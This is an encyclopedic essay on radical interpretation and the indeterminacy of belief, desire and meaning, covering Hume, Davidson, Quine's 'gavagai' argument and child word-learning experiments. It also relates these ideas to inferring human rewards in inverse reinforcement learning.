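# Radical interpretation, the intentional stance and the indeterminacy of belief and desire

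## How actions are explained by beliefs and desires, and why many pairs fit

People explain what others do by what they believe and what they want. A woman walks to the kitchen because she wants tea and thinks there is some in the cupboard. Philosophers call beliefs and desires propositional attitudes, which are mental states directed at a proposition, such as believing that it will rain or wanting it to rain. An interpretation of a person assigns beliefs and desires to her and, if she speaks, meanings to her words. Radical interpretation is interpreting someone with no prior knowledge of what she believes, wants or means.

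W. V. O. Quine and Donald Davidson made this exercise a central problem of philosophy in the second half of the twentieth century. David Lewis offered his own version, and Daniel Dennett developed a related idea, the intentional stance, which is predicting a system's behavior by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. All four had to deal with the fact that more than one combination of beliefs and desires can explain any action. Philosophers still disagree over whether anything makes one combination the correct one. The question also matters in practice because engineers now build machines that work out what people want by watching them.

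### The belief-desire model

On the usual account of action, a desire supplies a goal and a belief supplies a way of reaching it. Philosophers call this the belief-desire model and trace it to the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume. In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, Hume argued that reason alone never moves anyone to act. Abstract reasoning such as arithmetic has no effect by itself. A merchant, for example, adds up his accounts because he wants to pay what he owes. Reasoning about causes and effects comes closer to action, but knowing that one thing causes another matters only to someone who cares about one of the two. Reason therefore directs an impulse that comes from elsewhere. It cannot hold an impulse back either, since only a contrary impulse could do that. Hume concluded that reason "is, and ought only to be the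 slave of the passions".

Hume thought a desire can be criticised only if a false belief accompanies it. Someone who longs for a fruit may stop when she learns that it tastes bad, and her mistake was in what she believed about the fruit. Without such a false belief, he thought, no desire is contrary to reason, not even a preference for the destruction of the whole world over a scratched finger. This makes interpretation harder, because an interpreter who agrees cannot rule out a desire merely because it is bizarre. Hume also noticed that some desires are so calm that people know them more by their effects than by any feeling. Someone with such a desire may have to infer it from her own conduct, much as an onlooker would.

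"Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963, reprinted in Davidson's *Essays on Actions and Events*, 2001) gave the belief-desire model its modern form. Davidson argues that someone who acts for a reason has a pro attitude towards actions of a certain kind and believes that her action is of that kind. He calls this pair the primary reason. Pro attitudes include moral views, economic prejudices, sudden urges and even a lifelong yen to drink a can of paint, in someone who never thinks it worth doing. A reason explains an action only under some descriptions. Suppose a man flips a switch, turns on the light, illuminates the room and, without knowing it, alerts a prowler. These are four descriptions of one action, and his wish to turn on the light explains why he flipped the switch but not why he alerted the prowler.

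Many of Davidson's contemporaries denied that reasons could be causes, a consensus that *Reasons, actions, and the will* credits him with demolishing. They held that a reason explains an act by fitting it into a familiar pattern, as when we learn that a driver who raised his arm was signalling a turn. Davidson agreed that reasons do this, but thought the account was incomplete because a person can have a reason to do something, and do it, yet not do it for that reason. The driver might know he ought to signal but raise his arm to wave at a friend. For Davidson, the reason he acted on is the one that caused him to raise it. An observer who sees only the arm can't tell which reason that was. Even knowing the agent's intention may not settle why he acted. James goes to church to please his mother, and he may do so because he enjoys pleasing her, thinks it right, or regards it as his duty.

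A notion as broad as "pro attitude" can make the belief-desire model uninformative. Lewis let "desire" cover every state that moves people, and he granted that the model might then be a trivial truth. Piper quotes him in *The Belief-Desire Model of Motivation* and observes that Humpty Dumpty also claimed the right to use words as he liked. For the model to be informative, "desire" has to mean more than whatever moved the agent.

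### How desires differ from beliefs

Elizabeth Anscombe, writing in 1957, imagined a man shopping from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the list and the purchases disagree, the man has made a mistake in his shopping. If the detective's record and the purchases disagree, the mistake is in the record. Beliefs resemble the record, in that they should match the world. Desires resemble the list, in that the world should come to match them. Philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit. (They attach the labels "mind-to-world" and "world-to-mind" inconsistently, so it is safer to ask which side has to change.)

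Michael Smith, in *The Moral Problem* (1994), turned the metaphor of direction of fit into a claim about how beliefs and desires behave. Roughly, a person's belief that the floor is dry tends to disappear when she has a perception of a wet floor, whereas her desire that the floor be dry tends to survive that perception and disposes her to fetch a mop. Sobel and Copp (2001), in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, admire this formulation but argue that it fails. An experienced driver who sees what looks like a puddle on a hot road has no tendency to stop believing that the road is dry. One could require that the driver trust the appearance, but trusting it already involves believing something, so the definition of belief would be circular. The definition of desire also has counterexamples. A fair-weather fan wants her football team to win, but stops wanting this as the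 team starts to lose. These cases count against direction of fit as a definition, but less so as a rough description of two different roles, and most of what follows needs only the rough description.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), the most widely held theory identifies a desire with a disposition to act, and a common refinement says the disposition is to do whatever one *believes* is likely to bring about the thing desired. Suppose Janet wants a yellow mango. She will go to the fridge if she thinks there is one in it, to the shop if she thinks there is not, and nowhere if she thinks mangoes are out of season. An interpreter can therefore treat her trip to the fridge as evidence that she wants a mango only by assuming something about her beliefs, and as evidence of what she believes about the fridge only by assuming something about her desires.

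In Smith, Lewis and Johnston (1989), *Dispositional Theories of Value*, Smith calls beliefs and desires distinct existences, meaning that what a person believes about the world is separate from what she wants to do in light of it. Smith (2024), in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, abandons several of his earlier views but keeps the pairing of an intrinsic desire, a desire for something for its own sake, with a belief about means. If beliefs and desires are separate, an interpreter can change one and compensate by changing the other.

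Some philosophers deny that action needs a separate desire. Thomas Nagel argued in 1970 that if the prospect of future happiness moves someone to act, it follows that she wants to be happy in future, but this "want" may only restate the fact that the prospect moved her. Philippa Foot and John McDowell took up the argument, and Jonathan Dancy extended it to all desires. Pigden, in *A Niggle at Nagel*, replies that it defeats at most one poor argument for Hume's view, since it does not rule out a desire as a cause of the action. T. M. Scanlon (1998) held that a rational person who judges that she has compelling reason to act needs nothing further to move her. Copp and Sobel (2002), in *Desires, Motives, and Reasons*, answer that she must also be disposed to act on such judgements, though they leave room for Scanlon's claim that this disposition is not itself a desire. Smith points to perverse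 agents, who are moved by considerations that they know count against the act. Others treat desires as a kind of belief. *Might desires be beliefs about normative reasons for action?* defends one such view, while Lewis, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, argued that equating the strength of a desire with belief in a thing's goodness produces contradictions within standard decision theory. The interpreter's difficulty remains whichever side is right, because a belief that there is reason to stay dry trades off against a belief about the weather just as a desire to stay dry does.

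### One umbrella, many explanations

A woman leaves for work with an umbrella. Suppose she carries it whenever the probability she gives to rain, times the benefit of staying dry, is greater than the inconvenience of carrying it. (Smith also computes the expected desirability of an act by multiplying expectations by desirability.) Let the inconvenience be 2. If she puts the chance of rain at 0.3 and the benefit at 10, the product is 3 and she takes the umbrella. If she puts the chance at 0.6 and the benefit at 5, the product is again 3 and she still takes it. Someone who thinks rain unlikely but hates getting wet therefore acts the same way as someone who expects rain but minds getting wet half as much.

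In fact the choice does not even show that the product is 3, only that it is more than 2. An observer could do better by making the umbrella heavier until she leaves it at home. Say she gives up when the cost reaches 3. The observer now knows the product exactly, and still every pair on the curve

benefit = 3 / probability

fits: 0.1 with 30, 0.5 with 6, certainty with 3. Other choices would narrow things down. A person who puts the chance of rain at 0.6 should pay fifty cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it rains, and a person who puts it at 0.3 should not. How much a complete record of choices would fix is a matter for theorems about rational preference.

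So far she has reasoned well. Drop that assumption, and let *k* stand for the weight that her decision gives to the product, so that she carries the umbrella when

*k* × probability × benefit > cost.

A sound reasoner has *k* = 1. Someone who gives rain too much weight when deciding might have *k* = 2, and someone who barely thinks ahead might have *k* = 0.5. If the observer does not know how well she reasons, he can't work out her desire even when he knows her belief exactly. Suppose he knows for certain that she puts the chance of rain at 0.3 and that she gives up at a cost of 3. The benefit must be 10 if she is a sound reasoner, but it would be 5 if *k* = 2 and 20 if *k* = 0.5.

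Stranger stories also fit what she does. Perhaps she would love to get soaked, enjoys the weight of the umbrella, and always picks the option she values less. Every value in the original story then changes sign. Carrying the umbrella is worth −0.3 × 10 + 2 = −1 to her and leaving it is worth 0, so she carries it. Nobody would believe this of her, but the way she handles umbrellas doesn't rule it out.

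Computer scientists face the same problem when they build a value learner, a machine that infers what a person wants from evidence such as behaviour and then acts on the result. They usually represent the person's desires by a reward function, which assigns each outcome a number for how good it is for her. The planner is the rule that turns the reward function into behaviour. It can be rational or flawed, and false beliefs are one thing that can make it flawed. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies the reward function and the machine looks for behaviour that scores well. Inverse reinforcement learning instead infers the reward function from observed behaviour.

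That inference needs some assumption about the planner. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) recount in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that early methods selected the reward function under which a person's behaviour most outperforms the alternatives. Many later methods assume that people are noisily rational, meaning that they make mistakes but choose better options more often than worse ones. This assumption can accommodate occasional mistakes but leads to wrong inferences when the mistakes are systematic. If the woman forgets her umbrella every Monday, researchers using such a method will tend to infer that she does not mind the rain on Mondays. Some researchers therefore model particular biases, such as short-sighted planning, and infer them together with the preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that, without any assumption about the planner,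 every reward function is compatible with everything the person does.

### A hidden fact, no fact, or one fact in two notations

Philosophers who agree that many pairs fit can still disagree about what this means. On one reading, there is a fact about what the woman believes and wants, but the available evidence fits more than one interpretation. This is called underdetermination. In the same way, a detective's evidence can fit two suspects equally well even though one of them committed the crime. The choice between the two simplest accounts of the umbrella seems to be underdetermined. If a forecaster the woman trusted announced that rain was certain, she would put up with any inconvenience below 10 if her benefit were 10, but only with inconvenience below 5 if it were 5. Her choices would then show which account had been true all along.

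Indeterminacy is the stronger claim that no fact, known or unknown, makes one of the rival interpretations correct. Quine held this about the meanings of words, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* describes his scepticism as "not epistemological but constitutive". An inability to find such a fact does not show that none exists, so the claim needs a further premise. Quine thought that linguistic meaning contains nothing beyond what observable behaviour reveals, so if two translations fit all possible behaviour, nothing else could make one of them correct. Someone who thinks that beliefs and desires are states of the brain can accept that two interpretations fit all possible behaviour and still maintain that one of them is false.

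The pairs may also be different ways of describing the same beliefs and desires, just as twenty degrees Celsius and sixty-eight degrees Fahrenheit are the same temperature. Multiplying the benefit and the cost in the umbrella example by ten, to 100 and 20, changes nothing about the woman. Armstrong and Mindermann treat this kind of ambiguity as unproblematic, since adding a constant to a reward function, or multiplying it by a positive number, doesn't change the order of preferences. They distinguish it from ambiguity that an observer could remove by watching an optimal agent in enough different environments. They consider ambiguity about how rational the person is worse than either, because further watching might not remove it.

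It is not always obvious whether two explanations of someone's actions differ only in notation. A woman who wants to stay dry and chooses well would do the same thing in every situation as a woman who wants to get soaked and always chooses badly. A value learner acting on her behalf would need to distinguish these descriptions, even if they seem to describe one person, because it ought to hand her an umbrella on the first and take hers away on the second.

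Philosophers disagree about which of these readings is right. Quine denies that there is a fact to find, at least about translation. Those who take beliefs and desires to be inner states think there is a fact, but that behaviour doesn't reveal it. Davidson compares the remaining choice between interpretations to a choice between notations. Lewis expects the constraints on interpretation to leave almost nothing open, and Dennett accepts that two rival interpretations can both be right.

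## Quine: no fact settles between rival translations

Quine came to doubt that there are facts about what people believe by thinking about translation. Quine (1960), in *Word and Object*, imagines a linguist who meets a people with whom no outsider has ever had contact. Nobody can interpret for him, and the language has no known relatives. He can observe only what happens around the speakers and how they respond to it. Quine calls his task radical translation. (Davidson later widened it to radical interpretation.)

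### From one remark to a dictionary

A rabbit runs past, a speaker says "Gavagai", and the linguist writes down "Rabbit" as a guess. To test it, he has to say "Gavagai?" in many different circumstances and note whether the speaker agrees, disagrees or does neither. Waiting for further remarks is a poor test because people volunteer sentences one at a time. If the language had one-word sentences meaning "Animal", "White" and "Rabbit", the linguist might never learn that a speaker who says the third would also have accepted the first.

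For this the linguist needs to recognise yes and no, and gestures can mislead him. Suppose he keeps hearing "Evet" and "Yok" in reply. He can repeat a speaker's own remarks back to her and see which word he gets, or answer her remarks with each word in turn and see which leaves her calmer. Quine admits that these methods are inconclusive, but they give the linguist a working hypothesis, which he can drop if everything afterwards goes badly.

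The linguist also needs to know what prompts the speaker's answer. If the sentence meant that someone was away tracking a giraffe, the speaker would agree to it all day, with or without a rabbit in view. So the linguist asks, presents something, and asks again. If the answer changes from no to yes, what he presented prompted the change. Quine defines the affirmative stimulus meaning of a sentence as the class of all stimulations that would change a speaker's answer from no to yes in this way. The negative stimulus meaning is the class of those that would change it from yes to no, and the stimulus meaning is the pair. A sentence's stimulus meaning is defined for one speaker at one time.

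A visual stimulation is a pattern of light reaching the eyes over a short period. Quine compares responses to stimulations rather than to rabbits because a good enough fake rabbit would prompt the same answer. "Gavagai" has the same stimulus meaning as "Rabbit" if the stimulations that make the speaker accept "Gavagai" would make the linguist accept "Rabbit", and the same holds for rejection. Whether the two match is a matter of fact, though the linguist may be wrong about it.

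The linguist can also translate words for "not" and "and". Adding a word for "not" to a short sentence that people accept makes them reject it, and vice versa. If a translation has people accepting "*p* and not *p*", the linguist should suspect the translation, because Quine thinks that beyond a certain point bad translation is more likely than silliness. He cites Neil Wilson's principle of charity, a precursor of the principle Davidson later built on.

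These methods work for only a few sentences. To translate the rest, the linguist divides what he hears into words and pairs them with English words and constructions, including plural endings, pronouns and "is the same as". Quine calls these pairings analytical hypotheses. The linguist can use them to arrive at "All rabbits are men reincarnate" as the translation of a sentence that the whole community firmly believes. No stimulation would independently confirm that translation. He can defend it only by appealing to the hypotheses that produced it, so the absence of trouble with his translations is no evidence that they are right.

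### Three dictionaries for one language

The linguist has translated the sentence "Gavagai", but he does not yet know what the word "gavagai" refers to. Wherever there is a rabbit, there is also an undetached rabbit part (such as an attached ear) and a rabbit stage (a brief slice of a rabbit's life). Pointing can't distinguish them, because anyone who points at one also points at the others. The linguist has to ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, and for that he needs the speakers' expression for "the same".

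Suppose they have an expression "plik" that seems to do this job. The linguist points to a rabbit's ear and then to its foot, asks "Gavagai plik gavagai?", and the speaker says yes. An ear and a foot are different parts, so "gavagai" apparently means *rabbit*. But as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains in discussing a question of this kind, that conclusion assumes a translation of "the same". The linguist could adjust that translation too:

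| Expression | Rabbit dictionary | Part dictionary | Stage dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| gavagai | rabbit | undetached rabbit part | rabbit stage |
| plik | is the same as | is part of the same animal as | is a stage of the same animal as |
| "is", before "white" | is | is part of an animal that is | is |
| "There are two gavagai" | There are two rabbits | There are parts of two rabbits | There are stages of two rabbits |

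The speaker's yes is correct under all three dictionaries, because the ear and the foot are parts of one animal, and the linguist pointed to successive stages of it. She says no if he points to two different rabbits, and yes if he points to one rabbit in the morning and again in the evening. Both answers are also correct under all three dictionaries.

Quine thought that translators could extend such adjustments to a whole language. He had no complete example, since producing one would mean translating an entire language a second time in a different way. He thought it possible because the linguist can translate so few sentences on independent evidence and must build so much on them.

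### The argument from physics

In *On the Reasons for Indeterminacy of Translation*, Quine (1970) argues that readers made too much of his rabbit example. As whole sentences, "Rabbit", "Rabbit stage" and "Undetached rabbit part" have the same stimulus meaning, so any of them will do as a translation of "Gavagai". The example illustrates only the inscrutability of reference, the claim that nothing settles which things a word refers to. Quine found a real case in Japanese, where speakers count oxen with a numeral, a noun and a small word called a classifier. One can attach the classifier to the numeral and take the noun to refer to individual oxen, or attach it to the noun and read the phrase as "five head of cattle". The sentence as a whole means the same on either reading.

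Quine's indeterminacy of translation is the stronger claim that rival dictionaries can disagree about whole sentences, even about whether what a speaker said is true. He argues for this with an example from physics. Two physical theories, A and B, can contradict each other and still both fit every possible observation. Suppose a translator who accepts A is translating a foreign physicist. He can translate the physicist's observation reports by matching stimulus meanings, but A and B agree about all of those, so he is free to translate the physicist as believing either theory.

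Newton's mechanics illustrates the point, though the example is not Quine's. Newton thought that bodies have absolute velocities, but under his laws only relative velocities and accelerations make an observable difference. Suppose one dictionary translates a foreign Newtonian physicist as saying that the centre of the solar system is at rest. A second dictionary adds ten kilometres per second in a fixed direction to every absolute velocity he mentions, so it translates him as saying that the centre is moving. This changes no relative velocity or acceleration, so both dictionaries translate his observation reports identically, yet they attribute contradictory beliefs to him. Asking him which he believes would not settle the matter, because his answer would also need translating.

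Quine would let a translator prefer the first of these dictionaries because it is simpler. His argument needs two theories that translate about equally well, so that the choice depends on which one the translator happened to think of first. He describes this possibility but gives no actual example of two such theories. He also says that how much indeterminacy a reader must accept depends on how much of physics she thinks observation leaves open. If she thinks it leaves open only the most abstract theories, she need accept indeterminacy only in translating those. Quine himself thought indeterminacy extended to talk about ordinary objects.

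In later work Quine nearly gave up the idea that equally well-supported theories can contradict each other. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he came to count two theories as rivals only if nobody can convert one into the other term by term. By that test, the two versions of Newton's theory that disagree about absolute rest are a single theory in two notations, so a convincing example of rival theories is harder to construct than that disagreement suggests.

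### Why Quine concludes that there is no fact

Quine relies on physicalism to move from the linguist's failure to find out which dictionary is correct to the conclusion that there is no fact about which one is. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's formulation, either the physical facts fix the facts about a subject or there are no facts about it. They fix a gas's temperature, for example, because anyone who knows the average kinetic energy of its molecules knows its temperature. Quine thinks they don't fix which translation is correct. In his view, the physical facts that matter for meaning are facts about what speakers are disposed to accept and reject, and rival dictionaries fit all of those.

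A perfect brain scan might show how a bilingual pairs sentences between two languages, but Quine denies that it would show which pairing is right. He grants that a bilingual may have a particular pairing stored somehow in his nerves. But a second bilingual could pair the sentences differently and still agree with the first about everything they would say within either language. They would differ only when asked to translate.

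Chomsky objected in 1968 that all this is ordinary underdetermination. The evidence for any science fits more than one theory, yet nobody concludes that there is no fact about trees, and he saw no reason to treat linguistics differently. Quine answered that translation is underdetermined in a further way. Once we accept a theory of nature, we treat its account of trees as settling what trees are like, but a translator who has accepted the same theory can still attribute either A or B to the foreigner.

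This answer works only if the theory of nature contains nothing that settles meaning. Chomsky thinks that a speaker's mind contains a grammar, and a linguist who agrees will include that grammar in the theory of nature. Robert Kirk made a related point in 1986, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents as a dilemma. If stimulus meanings are the only facts that bear on translation, and they don't settle it, then indeterminacy follows without the argument from physics. If other facts bear on translation too, the argument from physics doesn't show that they fail to settle it. Kirk seems right that the physics adds little. The main question is whether meaning could consist in anything other than dispositions to speak, and Quine mostly assumes that it couldn't.

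Simon Blackburn, John Searle and Hans-Johann Glock object that indeterminacy would also apply to one's own words. If a woman said "rabbit", there would be no fact about whether she meant rabbits or their parts, yet people ordinarily seem to know what they mean without studying their own behaviour. Quine allows her to say that "rabbit" refers to rabbits, because he thinks talk of reference makes sense from within one's own language. His critics think this does not give her the knowledge she thought she had.

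### Belief as a dramatic idiom

Quine's scepticism does not extend to all reports of belief. "He believes there is a rabbit there" means roughly that he would accept some sentence whose stimulus meaning for him is that of "There's a rabbit" for us. On Quine's account, even a dog can believe this, if it can tell rabbits from other things. But most beliefs are not about what is in view. A report that someone believes that rabbits are men reincarnate relies on a dictionary for his language, so if nothing makes the dictionary correct, the same is true of the report.

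The usual account also treats belief as an attitude to a proposition, a meaning that sentences in different languages can share. *On How to Avoid the Indeterminacy of Translation* collects later passages in which Quine calls this idea of a proposition his real target.

Quine thinks that when people say what others believe and want, they are acting a part. They imagine themselves in the other person's state of mind and say what would come naturally to them there. They do this even for a mouse, putting its wish into words although mice have no language. How accurate the performance must be depends on its purpose. A father may say truly over dinner that his toddler thinks the moon is following their car, but a psychologist studying what toddlers understand by "following" might reject the same report.

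Quine agreed with the nineteenth-century philosopher Franz Brentano that nobody can define belief, desire and meaning without using other words of the same family. He took this to show that a separate science of the mind would have no subject matter, rather than that we need one. He thought talk of beliefs was indispensable in practice, but for describing "the true and ultimate structure of reality" he allowed only the physical constitution and behaviour of organisms. On this view, it is sensible to explain why a woman carries an umbrella by saying that she wants to stay dry, but a mistake to look for a further fact that makes this true.

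### Do the rival dictionaries work?

Gareth Evans argued in 1975 that the strange dictionaries fail once they have to cover more of the language. Williams (2007), in *Gavagai again*, illustrates Evans's argument with "white rabbit". Suppose "rabbit" applies to undetached rabbit parts and "white" applies to whatever is white. A brown rabbit with one white foot then has a part that is both "white" and "rabbit", so the speakers should say "white rabbit", but they don't. Suppose instead that "white" applies to the parts of white rabbits. That gives the right result for "white rabbit" but the wrong one for "white house". If "white" applies to the parts of any white thing, "white house" works, but the white foot is itself a white thing, so the brown rabbit counts as white again.

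Jerry Fodor added a case about ears. Nothing is both a rabbit and an ear. But a part of a rabbit's ear is also a part of the rabbit, so on the part dictionary something seems to be both.

Quine could avoid this problem because he allowed a dictionary to translate one word differently in different contexts. It could translate "white" one way beside "gavagai" and another way beside the word for a house, as the table above already does by mentioning animals. Evans wanted a reasonably simple theory of how the parts of a sentence contribute to its meaning, which such a list does not provide. He thought such a theory should have words refer to things whose boundaries the speakers notice and respond to. But he conceded that he had only tried some rival theories and found them inadequate, so a better rival might exist.

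Williams tries to build it. In his stage theory, "rabbit" refers to momentary stages, and "that rabbit was running" is true if the present stage has an earlier counterpart, roughly another stage of the same animal, that was running. A similar theory for parts uses counterparts at other places. If one rabbit spends Tuesday in a hutch, the stage theory seems to put infinitely many rabbits there, but a Quinean can count stages that are counterparts of one another as one rabbit. Williams also has to let some predicates apply over intervals of time, because John may have read *War and Peace* yesterday without there being any moment at which he read it.

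The strange theories are thus more resilient than Evans's examples suggest, but also more complicated. The real disagreement is over whether the complication counts against their truth. Quine accepts that linguists prefer to interpret short words as referring to whole, conspicuous things, but he considers this a sensible working rule, not a law about the speakers. Requiring that a word refer to whatever causes people to use it would not rule out the strange theories either, since a rabbit, its parts and its stages are all present when someone says "Gavagai". In this respect Quine's alternatives are harder to dismiss than Hilary Putnam's later reassignments of reference, which can pair words with objects that have nothing to do with their use.

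### Blickets and stads

Quine also thought that a child at first uses "mama" and "water" in the same way, for scattered portions of experience, and learns to tell individual objects from stuff by mastering grammar such as "a", "another" and the plural. In *Ontological categories guide young children's inductions of word meaning*, Soja, Carey and Spelke (1991) tested this on two-year-olds, most of whom had little command of that grammar.

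An experimenter showed a child an unfamiliar object, such as a copper pipe fitting, and said "This is my blicket". The child then had to choose whether the blicket was a plastic fitting of the same shape or several pieces of copper. In other trials the experimenter called a substance, such as a pile of hair gel, "my stad", and the child chose between a different substance arranged in the same way and the same gel arranged differently. If children extend words to whatever looks most similar overall, they should rely on the same features in both kinds of trial.

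The children treated objects and substances differently. In the first experiment, the objects had more interesting shapes than the piles, which might have drawn attention to shape, so in the second Soja and colleagues used simple objects and elaborate piles. The results hardly changed. In the second experiment, two-year-olds chose the match in shape and number 89% of the time for objects and 32% for substances. Children of two and a half did so 91% and 16% of the time. Guessing would give 50%.

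Grammar made little difference either. The half of the children who heard informative phrases such as "a blicket" and "some stad" did no better than those who heard "my". Among the two-year-olds, command of the relevant grammar was almost uncorrelated with success (0.06 in one experiment and 0.04 in the other), though the older group showed a small correlation of 0.34. A third experiment tested whether children simply prefer whole objects. Asked which item they would like to play with, twelve two-year-olds chose the whole object 65% of the time, well short of 89%.

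These results are strong evidence against Quine's account of learning. They show that children make the distinction before they learn the grammar from which Quine thought they acquired it. The children already knew many nouns, so the results don't show that the distinction comes before all language. Smith, Colunga and Yoshida (2003) likewise describe young children as extending new names differently for animals, objects and substances.

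It is less clear that they count against indeterminacy. Suppose a child took "blicket" to mean *undetached blicket part*. The child would still choose the intact plastic fitting, which is full of such parts, over the loose pieces of copper, which contain no undetached parts of a pipe fitting. The experiment distinguishes words for objects from words for stuff, but it was not designed to detect the difference between Quine's rival translations.

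If children everywhere tend to pick out whole objects, that would explain why a linguist and a speaker so easily settle on "rabbit", and Quine could accept the explanation. But it is evidence of a fact about meaning only if how a child learns a word helps to fix what the word refers to. That seems plausible, and many psychologists would take it for granted, but Quine denies it when he limits the relevant facts to dispositions.

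### From dictionaries to rewards

Researchers who infer rewards from behaviour face a similar trade-off. Let *p* be a planner, *R* a reward function, and *p*(*R*) the behaviour that results. Define another planner *q* by the rule *q*(*R*) = *p*(−*R*), so that *q* does with any reward what *p* would do with its opposite. Then

*q*(−*R*) = *p*(*R*).

The two planner and reward pairs produce the same behaviour in every situation, so the woman who wants to get soaked and always chooses badly carries the same umbrella. Reversing the reward corresponds to translating "gavagai" as "rabbit part", and changing the planner corresponds to retranslating "plik". The second change makes up for the first, which keeps the woman's behaviour fixed in one case and the speakers' dispositions fixed in the other. Asking questions doesn't help, because the linguist's questions contain the words he is unsure about,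 and the woman's answer to "Do you want to stay dry?" is more behaviour, which a perverse enough planner would also explain.

The comparison holds less well for practical consequences. The rabbit and part dictionaries are meant to agree about which sentences are true, so a visitor could use either to find food, whereas a machine that gets the sign of a reward wrong will do the opposite of what the person wants. Quine's argument from physics is a closer match because its rival translations contradict each other.

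The evidence differs too, since Quine never produced a complete rival dictionary, while the reversed reward takes one line to construct and Armstrong and Mindermann proved the general result. But their theorem is about what we can infer from behaviour, so it implies indeterminacy only if we add Quine's premise that nothing beyond a person's dispositions could settle what she wants.

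## Davidson: interpretation requires charity, and what it leaves open is harmless

Davidson agreed with Quine that an outside observer can discover everything there is to know about meaning, but he drew a milder conclusion. He thought an interpreter who begins with no knowledge of people's beliefs or language can work out what they think and mean by assuming that they are mostly right and mostly rational. The interpreter will still have some choices to make, but Davidson considered these no more worrying than the choice between Fahrenheit and Celsius.

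Davidson also changed the interpreter's task. Quine's linguist writes a dictionary, which helps only people who understand the language it translates into. A person can know that a Finnish sentence translates an Estonian one and understand neither. Davidson's interpreter instead states the conditions under which each sentence is true. Ludwig (2011), in *Donald Davidson*, points out that Quine's linguist also matches sentences to the stimulation of speakers' senses, whereas Davidson's interpreter matches them to things that he and the speakers can both see, such as rabbits.

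### Two unknowns

Suppose a speaker accepts "Gavagai" as a hare runs past. The word may mean *rabbit*, and she has mistaken the hare for one, or it may cover hares as well, and she has made no mistake. The interpreter could work out what the word means if he knew what she believed, or the reverse, but he knows neither. Davidson compared the sentences a person accepts to the result of two forces, meaning and belief, and many pairs of forces have the same result.

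He looked for evidence that the interpreter could collect before knowing either. Someone holds a sentence true if she believes that it is true. A visitor who hears a congregation recite a creed in an unfamiliar language can be fairly sure that they hold it true, though he has no idea what it commits them to. Davidson assumed that an interpreter could detect this attitude from simpler behaviour, and that for most of a speaker's beliefs there is some sentence expressing it that she holds true. (He later adapted decision theory to bring in desires as well.)

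### From "Gavagai" to a truth condition

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* sets out how the interpreter gets from this evidence to a meaning. He begins with a single observation:

*On Saturday at noon she holds "Gavagai" true, and a rabbit is visible to her.*

After many more observations of her and her neighbours, with rabbits and without, he generalises:

*A speaker of this language holds "Gavagai" true at a time if and only if a rabbit is visible to that speaker then.*

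So far this is ordinary induction about when people accept a sentence. The next step needs charity. The interpreter assumes that speakers are generally right about what is in front of them, so the conditions under which they hold the sentence true are also the conditions under which it is true:

*"Gavagai", spoken by someone at a time, is true if and only if a rabbit is visible to that speaker then.*

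By assuming what the speakers believe, he has left meaning as the only unknown.

The interpreter can't repeat this for every sentence, because a language has no limit on how many sentences it can form. Davidson therefore borrowed a method from the logician Alfred Tarski, who had shown how to derive the truth conditions of every sentence in a formal language from a finite set of rules. Ludwig illustrates it with a fragment of French. "Marie" refers to Mary. A name followed by "dort" is true if and only if the person it refers to is sleeping. Putting "ce n'est pas le cas que" in front of a sentence produces one that is true if and only if the original is not. It follows that "Ce n'est pas le cas que Marie dort" is true if and only if Mary is not sleeping. The interpreter guesses at rules like these and checks the truth conditions that follow from them against the sentences speakers hold true.

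Correct truth conditions do not guarantee correct meanings. "Snow is white" is true if and only if grass is green, simply because snow is white and grass is green. Davidson first thought that rules with such odd results would also have false consequences elsewhere, such as that "That is white" is true of a lawn. John Foster and Brian Loar objected in 1976 that some wrong rules would pass this test. In one of Ludwig's examples, a name followed by "dort" is true if and only if the person is sleeping and 2 + 2 = 4. This rule gives the right truth conditions for every French sentence it covers, even in imaginary circumstances, because 2 + 2 is always 4. Yet nobody who says "Marie dort" is talking about arithmetic. Davidson responded by relying more on the interpreter's evidence and on the demand that the rules hold as laws, but Ludwig doubts that even the simplest set of laws that fits the evidence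 must give the right meanings.

The interpreter's first results are provisional. Suppose the speaker accepts "Gavagai" at dusk when the only thing in view is a rabbit-shaped stone. The interpreter could conclude that the word applies to such stones too. But if she creeps up on the stone with a net, then laughs and walks away, he makes better sense of her by supposing that she mistook it for a rabbit. He keeps adjusting the beliefs and meanings he attributes to her to fit each other until further evidence no longer forces changes.

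### Coherence and correspondence

Davidson later divided charity into two principles, coherence and correspondence. Under coherence, the interpreter assumes that the speaker's attitudes mostly fit together logically. This lets him identify her logical words, such as those for "not" and "and", and with them the structure of her sentences. Under correspondence, he assumes that she responds to the same features of the world as he would, and that her simplest beliefs are about whatever causes them.

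The interpreter needs both coherence and correspondence. If he relied only on coherence, he could interpret a village as telling a long, consistent story about a kingdom under the sea. Correspondence alone would let him match "Gavagai" to rabbits, but he could not interpret sentences about gods or debts, because he reaches those only through their logical connections to sentences he has already matched.

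Correspondence matters most for remarks about what is in plain view, since mistakes about other things are easier to understand. Davidson sometimes told interpreters to maximise agreement with the speaker, advice the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers misleading. An interpreter should expect some false beliefs about tides from a woman who has always lived inland and has heard about the sea only from a cousin who makes things up. Coherence does not have to be perfect either. Davidson accepted that people sometimes act against their own judgement and tried to explain how this is possible.

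### Holism

Someone who believes that a rabbit ran past presumably also believes that rabbits are animals and that they are smaller than houses. She could lack any one of these other beliefs, but if she lacked nearly all of them, it would no longer be clear that her belief was about rabbits. Davidson held that an attitude has its content because of its place among a person's other attitudes, and that the same goes for the meanings of her words. Philosophers call this view holism.

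Because of holism, an interpreter cannot test one attribution by itself. Suppose an interpreter decides that a man believes rabbits are his ancestors reborn, and then sees him eating rabbit stew. The interpreter may be wrong about the belief, the man may see nothing wrong with eating his ancestors, or the word translated as "ancestor" may mean something else. An interpreter can usually keep one attribution by changing another, so he has to judge the interpretation as a whole.

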